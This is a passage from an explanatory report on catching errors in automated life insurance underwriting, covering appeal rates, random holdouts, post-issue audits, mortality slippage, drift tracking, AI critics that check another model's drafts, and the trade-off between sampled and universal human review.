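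A reviewer who never worked on the case is independent of the first underwriter but may still depend on the model. Suppose her screen shows only the reason "undisclosed diabetes" and a guideline that calls for a decline. She confirms the decline because it fits the reason, and she never sees that the pharmacy record has another person's date of birth on it. To catch such a mistake, she needs the source documents and whatever the applicant has sent. She also needs the authority to change the decision.

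### How often appeals succeed

No insurer or regulator appears to have published how often applicants contest life underwriting decisions or how often they win. The closest current figures are for appeals against US health insurers' refusals to pay for treatment, and the health policy organization KFF has analyzed several sets of these figures. In the table, "advance requests" are requests for approval before treatment, and "claims" are bills for treatment already given.

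| Health insurance decisions, for comparison only | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans, mostly for people over 65), advance requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, at least in part |
| Medicare Advantage, standard advance requests at the largest insurers, 2025 | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes), same basis, 2025 | Not reported | 47% |
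| Federal Marketplace (plans people buy themselves), same basis, 2025 | Not reported | 43% |
| Federal Marketplace, claims, 2024 | Under 1% | 34% |

The top row comes from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, the three 2025 rows from its *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), and the bottom row from its *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

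A high success rate doesn't prove that the original decisions were bad. As KFF points out, the insurer may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied only on appeal. Success rates also varied widely among Medicare Advantage insurers, from 40 percent at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90 percent at Centene.

Outside review may explain part of the difference between programs. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programs. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to examine appeals closely the first time. Life insurance applicants who are declined have no comparable automatic review.

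People also can't appeal if they don't know they have the right to. In a 2023 survey cited by KFF, 40 percent of adults with health insurance believed they could appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51 percent were unsure. Appeals could be more or less common in life insurance. Declined applicants can apply to another company instead, which patients who need an operation can't easily do. But applicants often have an agent who earns a commission only if an insurer accepts them, so the agent may push for reconsideration.

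### Why appeals cannot replace review

Suppose an insurer's software declines 3,000 applicants a year, 150 of them wrongly. If a tenth of those 150 appeal and all of them win, the insurer corrects 15 errors and leaves 135. At the 2024 Medicare Advantage rates of appeal and success, it would correct about 14, and at the Marketplace rates for claims, probably none. People with a good case may appeal more often than others, so these averages could be too pessimistic, but the gap between errors made and errors corrected is very large. An underwriter who reviewed every proposed decline and caught 60 percent of the errors would correct 90. For appeals to correct as many, 60 percent of the wrongly declined applicants would have to appeal and all of them would have to win.

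Reviewing all 3,000 declines at $50 a file would cost $150,000. If a tenth of the 60 wrongly declined applicants the underwriter missed then appealed successfully, the insurer would correct 96 errors, 81 more than with appeals alone. Each extra correction would cost about $1,850, which is more than the $500 profit the insurer was assumed to lose on a wrong decline but much less than the applicant's assumed loss of $10,000. An insurer that relies on appeals alone saves money mainly by leaving wrongly declined applicants to bear that loss.

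Applicants who appeal are an unrepresentative sample of those the insurer wronged, because appealing takes time, some confidence in dealing with companies and often a helpful agent or doctor. Someone who asked for the best rate class and was offered the next one may not suspect an error.

Nobody appeals an approval that was too generous. If an applicant gets the best rate class because a kidney result is missing, neither she nor her agent has a reason to object, even if they notice. Even a perfect appeals process would therefore not correct these mistakes, which are the insurer's most expensive.

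### Learning from reversals

An insurer that records why it changed a decision on appeal can help prevent the same error for other applicants. If a supplier mixed up two patients, the insurer should raise the error with the supplier and look for other applicants affected by the same problem. If a new test result changed the outcome, the model may have been right on the evidence it had. If the model misread a document that was already in the file, the insurer can search for similar declines, repair the model or tighten the threshold so that such cases go to an underwriter. Riskinfo's *Overturned Life Insurance Claims to be Reviewed* (2025) reports that Australia's code committee announced a similar inquiry into claims decisions that insurers or outside bodies later overturned.

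Counts of decisions reversed on appeal are a poor guide to where the model makes most of its errors. Suppose it wrongly declines 100 applicants who have agents and 100 who applied online without one. If 30 of the applicants with agents appeal successfully and 5 of the others do, the model will seem six times worse for people with agents. An insurer that adjusted its thresholds in response to these counts would help the group that was already better at getting errors corrected.

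Applicants appeal only to get better terms, so an insurer that learned from appeals alone would loosen its model's thresholds with each reversal and never find out which approved applications it should have refused.

For declines, the insurer can correct the bias in appeals data by having underwriters reassess a random sample of uncontested cases. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 declined applicants appeal and 60 of them turn out to be right. Judging by appeals alone, the insurer might conclude that 20 percent of its declines are wrong. If it then reassesses 300 of the other 2,700 and finds 9 errors, or 3 percent, it can estimate that about 81 of the uncontested declines were wrong. That makes about 141 wrong declines in total, or 4.7 percent of all declines, and more than half of them were never appealed.

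## Checks after the decision

Applicants don't appeal approvals that are too generous, so an insurer has to look for these errors itself. Some checks gather new evidence about the applicant, while others use only what the insurer already has.

| Check | What the insurer does | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | Fully underwrites a random share of applicants who qualified to skip the exam | Hidden smoking, understated weight, abnormal blood results | People who withdraw when asked for an exam |
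| Post-issue audit | Orders medical records after issuing the policy | Undisclosed diagnoses, substance abuse | Smoking, and illness in people who seldom see a doctor |
| Second review of a sample | Has another underwriter decide finished cases again from the same file | Misread evidence, misapplied guidelines | Facts that were never in the file |
| Tracking of overrides and drift | Watches how proposals, overrides and risk classes change over time | Sudden changes in the model, the applicants or the staff | Errors present from the start |
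| Mortality study | Compares actual deaths with expected deaths | The combined result of all errors | Nearly everything in the early years |

### What holdouts and audits find

Suppose the 45-year-old with high blood pressure qualifies to skip the exam, but the insurer's system randomly selects her as a holdout. She gives blood and urine samples, an underwriter decides with the full evidence, and the insurer compares the result with the class she would have received without the exam. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* recommends selecting holdouts only after every rule and model has run, and only from applicants the system would have approved. Earlier selection would include people the system was going to refer to an underwriter anyway, whose results can't be used to measure wrong approvals.

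Holding out one application in 20 corrects only about one in 20 wrong approvals. Munich Re therefore sees holdouts as a way to measure errors, and criticizes insurers that run them without using the results to improve their rules. It suggests several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year. Canadian insurers held out about 5 percent of eligible applications for $500,000 or more in 2025.

Applicants who expected a quick decision may withdraw when the insurer asks for an exam, either because it is inconvenient or because they know what it would reveal. Swiss Re's *Accelerated Underwriting in Focus* reports withdrawal rates from 10 percent to well over 30 percent. Suppose an insurer holds out 1,000 people for exams, 20 of whom it should decline. If 200 withdraw, including 10 of those 20, the insurer will find 10 declines among the remaining 800 and estimate the decline rate at 1.25 percent instead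 of 2 percent. Holdouts also make some applicants answer more honestly, because they know they might have to take an exam.

A post-issue audit is easier on the customer because she already has her policy. Swiss Re says companies should audit a random share of accelerated policies, usually 10 percent. Some insurers also run targeted audits on business they distrust, such as policies from a particular agent. Targeted audits may catch more errors per file, but the insurer can't use them to estimate its overall error rate.

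Swiss Re compared the reasons for changed decisions in about 12,500 holdouts and audits. Holdouts were relatively better at finding problems with weight, cholesterol, the liver and the kidneys. Audits more often found depression, heart conditions, strokes and substance abuse. Either check could find the early kidney disease in the earlier example, since it would probably show up in a new blood test and is already in the doctor's records. The two methods' strengths vary between studies. Swiss Re's holdouts were better at finding high blood pressure, but audits found it more often in Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*.

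Munich Re's audits confirmed the original class in 86 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for its holdouts, but the audits found more of the serious errors. The holdouts found many differences of one or two classes. They also found nine times as many applicants with a worse class than they deserved as the audits did. According to Munich Re, insurers typically design audits to look for misstatements or reasons to make a decision harsher. Audits also never reach people who don't buy the policy, which is often the case when the price offered is too high. An insurer that relies on audits alone will therefore seldom find out that it is overcharging people.

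In Gen Re's 2025 survey, 59 percent of companies used random holdouts, 41 percent used each of doctors' statements, electronic health records and monitoring of agents after issue, and 14 percent had no such controls. Companies that could estimate the share of cases they checked in 2024 put it, on average, at 9 percent for holdouts, 11 percent for each kind of medical record and 42 percent for agent monitoring. In a 2023 Society of Actuaries survey, the average holdout rate fell from 8 percent of eligible applications in 2019 to 4 percent in 2021, mainly because one company made a large cut.

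Electronic records arrive fast enough that an insurer can move part of the audit ahead of the decision. Munich Re had underwriters reassess more than 800 files with and without these records. With the records, underwriters declined 4 percent of the cases that would otherwise have received an accelerated offer and referred another 8 percent. The records also cleared up uncertain cases, so the share of applications decided without an exam rose from 68 to 79 percent.

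### Mortality slippage

Holdouts and audits identify applicants who were placed in the wrong risk class. Insurers convert these errors into mortality slippage, the extra mortality they take on because faster underwriting misses risks that full underwriting would have found. Suppose 10 percent of a fast-tracked group has twice the expected mortality and the other 90 percent has the expected rate. The group's mortality is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110 percent of expected, so slippage is 10 percent.

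Errors in real programs vary in size. The table applies the Society of Actuaries' factors to the average holdout results that 13 companies reported for 2019.

| Result of full underwriting | Share of holdouts | Assumed mortality | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better class | 6% | 75% | 4.5 |
| Same class | 79% | 100% | 79.0 |
| Slightly worse | 10% | 125% | 12.5 |
| Much worse | 2% | 200% | 4.0 |
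| Undisclosed smoker | 1% | 200% | 2.0 |
| Decline or postponement | 2% | 600% | 12.0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **114.0** |

Slippage is 14 percent, and the 2 percent of applicants whom the insurer should have declined or postponed account for 10 of those 14 points. If their mortality were 500 percent of normal instead of 600, slippage would be 12 percent. PartnerRe's *Surprise Findings* (2026) supports an average of about 550 percent, based on applicants' laboratory results and later deaths, but the figure varies widely between conditions.

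Published estimates are mostly between 9 and 15 percent.

| Source | Sample | Estimated slippage |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re | Over 37,000 holdouts and audits from more than 25 insurers | About 15% |
| Munich Re | Over 33,000 people in 30 programs, up to the end of 2023 | 12% from holdouts, 15% from audits |
| Society of Actuaries | Results for 2019–2022 from 13 to 15 companies with holdouts and 6 to 9 with audits | 15% from holdouts, 9% from audits |
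| Gen Re | Estimates by 26 insurers in 2025 | 6–15% at about two-thirds of companies |

Munich Re found more slippage in audits than in holdouts, while the Society of Actuaries found the reverse, possibly because different companies contributed to each figure. Munich Re's 2024 slippage study recommends using both methods. In Swiss Re's data, slippage ranged from about 5 percent to over 30 percent across individual programs, so the industry average is a poor substitute for an insurer's own figures. Programs that let more than half of eligible applicants skip the exam had about twice the slippage of those that let fewer than 40 percent skip it.

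Small samples are another problem, because the most expensive errors are rare. PartnerRe's *The Volatility Effect of Declinable Labs in Small Sample Sizes* simulated audits of 1,000 policies held by 50-year-old men. With typical medical data, the median sample contained nine men whom the insurer should have declined on laboratory results alone. By chance, a tenth of the samples contained five or fewer and a tenth contained 13 or more. If the insurer had planned for a profit of 5 percent of premium, these men's extra claims would reduce it to about 4 percent in a lucky sample and 1 percent in an unlucky one.

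The estimate also depends on what the insurer assumes about people the new process refuses. *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage Estimates* (Hu and Pickett, 2026) describes two possible assumptions. Suppose full underwriting would accept 900 of 1,000 applicants and decline 100, who have five times the mortality of those it accepts. A new process approves 860 of the 900, refuses the other 40 and wrongly approves 20 of the 100. If the 40 have average health for the 900, the approved group's mortality is 109 percent of what it would have been under full underwriting. If they are as ill as the people full underwriting declines, because the new process detects something that underwriters overlook, the figure is 91 percent. The same audit could therefore show that the new process is better or worse than full underwriting, depending on the assumption.

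These estimates measure the effect of skipping the exam, not the loss from removing the underwriter, since underwriters still review most accelerated applications. Munich Re found lower slippage on larger policies and suggests that more human review may be one reason, but insurers also require more data for those policies and sell them to different customers. To measure the effect of human review, an insurer could randomly assign cases from the same band to either an underwriter or the system, then audit both groups in the same way. Swiss Re advises insurers to record whether a person or an engine made each decision, and this comparison would require that record.

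### Second reviews, overrides and drift

A second review of a sample of decisions, like planted test cases, shows an insurer what its reviewers miss. The second underwriter should not see the first decision or the model's proposal. If she opens the records and finds a kidney result that the summary left out, the insurer knows that the first reviewer missed it too. But further reviews of the same file will not reveal an applicant's smoking if she never told any doctor about it.

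The insurer also needs to know how often underwriters disagree with each other. If the second underwriter disagrees with the model on 8 percent of files, and two underwriters working separately disagree on 6 percent, much of the 8 percent probably reflects ordinary differences in judgment. The Society of Actuaries' expert panel warned insurers against assuming that traditional underwriting is always right.

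Tracking overrides takes even less work, because the workflow system already records them. If overrides of diabetes cases double in a month, the guidelines may have changed since the model was last updated. A fall in overrides is as ambiguous as a high agreement rate. Cases the insurer has released from review have no overrides to track.

For those cases it can watch for drift, a gradual or sudden change in the model's inputs or results. Swiss Re gives the example of a company that used to put 30 percent of applicants in its best class and now puts 50 percent there. A sharp fall in the number of applicants who say they smoke would also be suspicious, because it would more likely mean that smokers were hiding their habit than that they had quit.

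Drift in the share of applicants in each class shows up quickly. If 1,000 people apply each month and 30 percent normally get the best class, chance alone will rarely move that share by more than about 3 percentage points, so a jump to 35 percent is worth investigating after one month. The cause may be harmless, such as an advertising campaign that reached healthier people. Checking for drift won't catch a constant error. If the language model has always omitted kidney results, the shares may never change.

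### Why deaths are a slow signal

An insurer ultimately wants to know how many of its customers die, but a reliable answer takes a long time. If one death is expected per 1,000 policies each year, an insurer with 10,000 policies would expect 10 deaths a year. A 10 percent rise in the death rate would add one death a year. But the count also varies by chance, with a standard error of about 3, roughly the square root of the expected number. The insurer therefore could not tell from one year's count whether the death rate had risen by 10 percent.

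With *E* expected deaths, a 10 percent rise adds 0.1 × *E*, and it reaches two standard errors when

*0.1 × E = 2 × √E*, which gives *E = 400*.

With 400 expected deaths, a 10 percent rise adds 40 deaths, which is twice the standard error of 20. If the threshold is two standard errors, a true rise of that size would cross it only about half the time, because the actual count is about as likely to fall below its average as above it. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, the insurer would need about 800 expected deaths.

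At one death per 1,000 policies a year, 400 expected deaths require 400,000 policy-years, equivalent to observing 10,000 policies for 40 years. The average company in Gen Re's survey placed 79,355 policies in 2024. If 12 percent of those came through a fully automated route, the company would add about 9,500 automated policies a year and take roughly nine years to accumulate 400,000 policy-years, assuming nobody cancelled. By then it would have issued more than 80,000 automated policies at prices that might be wrong.

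Pooling data from many companies provides enough deaths to analyze but creates other problems. *TOAMS 6 results reveal emerging mortality experience in U.S. individual life insurance* (Meng, 2026) reports on 17 companies and about 1.1 million deaths. The study appeared in January 2026 but covers 2018 to 2022, so the models used to underwrite some of those policies may no longer be in use. The pandemic also distorted the death rates. Mortality still differed between companies after the analysis adjusted for factors such as age and risk class. Meng suggests that underwriting criteria may explain some of the differences, but the data do not include those criteria. According to Swiss Re, some insurers still can't identify accelerated policies in their own claims systems.

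The worst errors may appear sooner. PartnerRe found that the mortality of people with declinable laboratory results was highest, relative to normal, soon after they applied, though the extra risk from very high weight stayed more constant. Such deaths are still few. If 2 percent of 10,000 policies went to people with five times the normal mortality, those 200 people would have about one death a year. An insurer can learn more from reading each early claim than from counting them, because the medical records may show what the model or the underwriter missed. In a 2024 survey by Gen Re, 38 percent of companies monitored early claims.

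Death records can be incomplete, and the causes they list are even less reliable. PartnerRe ended its analysis in 2018, partly because the US government's file of deaths has become less complete. In Vermont, medical examiners used summaries of medical records to write their own versions of 601 death certificates from 2015 and early 2016, without seeing the originals, which other people had completed. They found major errors in 51 percent of the originals, and in 59 percent of those for deaths in hospitals. An incorrect cause does not change the number of deaths, but it can hide why people died. If kidney disease killed a customer but the certificate lists only heart failure, an insurer that sorts its claims by cause will not connect her death to the missing test result.

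The SOA Research Institute (2025) and the research group LIMRA have asked insurers for data on deaths from 2018 to 2024, causes of death, and underwriting practices. This could fill the gap in Meng's data, although causes copied from death certificates would include any errors in the certificates.

### What an insurer can do about an error

If an audit finds that an applicant gave a false answer, the insurer may be able to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as if it had never existed and normally refunding the premiums. The false answer must have been material, meaning the truth would have changed the underwriting decision, and the two-year limit on contesting a policy applies.

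Companies differ in how readily they rescind policies. In a Society of Actuaries survey, five of 15 companies said they rescind in all circumstances when an audit shows that they should have declined someone, and 10 said they do so in some, often after lawyers have reviewed the case. One company said it rescinds perhaps one policy every few years. When asked about their reasons for rescinding, all 24 companies that answered selected material misrepresentation, 20 selected material nondisclosure, and none added a mistake of its own.

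The insurer normally has no such remedy if the applicant told the truth. Suppose the 45-year-old mentioned her kidney test in the interview and the model gave it no weight. If an audit a year later showed that she belonged in a worse class, the insurer could correct the model, stop similar open applications and charge future customers more, but it could not recover the loss on her policy or on others issued through the same error. A review before the decision protects the insurer equally well whether the applicant answered falsely or the model misread a true answer, provided the reviewer finds the problem.

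The checks are also poorly matched to the remedies. Munich Re found that 40 percent of the smokers in its audited programs had not admitted to smoking, a false answer that can justify rescission. But holdouts uncovered smokers more effectively than audits did, and they take place before there is a policy to rescind. Doctors don't always record whether a patient smokes, whereas insurers' laboratory tests look for a by-product of nicotine.

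### AI systems that check AI

A second AI system can check every file more cheaply than any underwriter could. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested such a check on 500 business insurance cases for which experienced underwriters had agreed on the right answers. One copy of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the documents and drafted a recommendation. A second copy, instructed to act as a skeptical reviewer, compared each fact in the draft with the documents and looked for places where the draft broke guidelines. The first copy then revised its draft once, and the design left the final decision to an underwriter.

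| Result on 500 cases | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 92% | 96% |
| Cases containing unsupported claims | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky businesses wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations on complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Computing cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

In one case, a restaurant's application said it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The first copy missed the contradiction and the critic found it. Overall, the critic caught 87 percent of real problems, and about one in eight of its warnings was unfounded. On simple cases, the critic raised accuracy only from 98 to 99 percent. At 26 cents a file, checking 100,000 applications would add $26,000 in computing costs, enough to pay for about 500 human reviews at the $50 each assumed earlier.

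Roy and Singh regard their results as an upper limit on what an insurer could expect in practice, because they used selected cases instead of ordinary business files. They also say life insurance would need its own tuning. Newer models may do better, but if the same model filled both roles, both copies could still make the same error. In the experiment, both copies missed that a daycare on the premises triggered a special rule.

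Adding more critics does not necessarily solve this. If two critics each miss 13 percent of problems independently, together they miss less than 2 percent. But if both are copies of the same model, the second may miss most of what the first missed. The combined figure could then stay close to 13 percent, and the critics' agreement would give the insurer false confidence.

The evidence a critic receives matters as much as its model. A critic can discover that the summary of the 45-year-old's records omits the kidney result only if it also reads the full records, and only if the scanning software didn't lose that page. An insurer can reduce shared errors by using a different model as the critic, giving it the original documents and adding fixed rules for facts that must be present. It should also have underwriters check a random sample of cases on which the two systems agree, since reviewing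 only disagreements would miss every shared error.

### Sampling and universal review with the same staff

The insurer in the earlier example now has 300,000 files a year, but its underwriters still have 50,000 hours. Suppose the model is wrong on 5 percent of files, or 15,000 a year, and that a 30-minute review catches 60 percent of errors while a 10-minute review catches 30 percent. Suppose also that the third of files with the highest estimated risk contains 70 percent of the errors. These rates are invented, and the calculation ignores correct proposals that reviewers wrongly change.

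| Use of the 50,000 hours | Files reviewed | Errors corrected before issue |
|---|---|---|
| Every file for 10 minutes | 300,000 | 4,500 |
| A random third for 30 minutes | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| The riskiest third for 30 minutes | 100,000 | 6,300 |

A random sample is a poor way to correct individual errors. It catches more of them than universal review only if cutting the time spent on each decision to a third reduces the catch rate to less than a third, which here means below 20 percent. That could happen if ten minutes were too short for an underwriter to open the records.

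Sampling is a far more efficient way to measure errors and find their causes. An insurer could fully re-underwrite 2,000 random files, at an hour each, using 4 percent of its staff time. If 100 were wrong, it would know the error rate was between about 4 and 6 percent. If half of those errors came from summaries that omitted laboratory results, fixing the summaries could prevent about 7,500 errors a year, which is more than universal review corrects in this example. The fix would keep preventing errors without further work. The other 48,000 hours would remain available for the riskiest files.

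This advantage depends on errors having a common cause that the insurer can repair. The repair also comes too late for policies the insurer has already issued. And a sample will probably miss a rare error. If a fault affects one file in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 has only an 18 percent chance of including any affected file. Among 300,000 files a year, about 30 would have the fault, and ten-minute reviews of every file would correct nine of them if they caught 30 percent.
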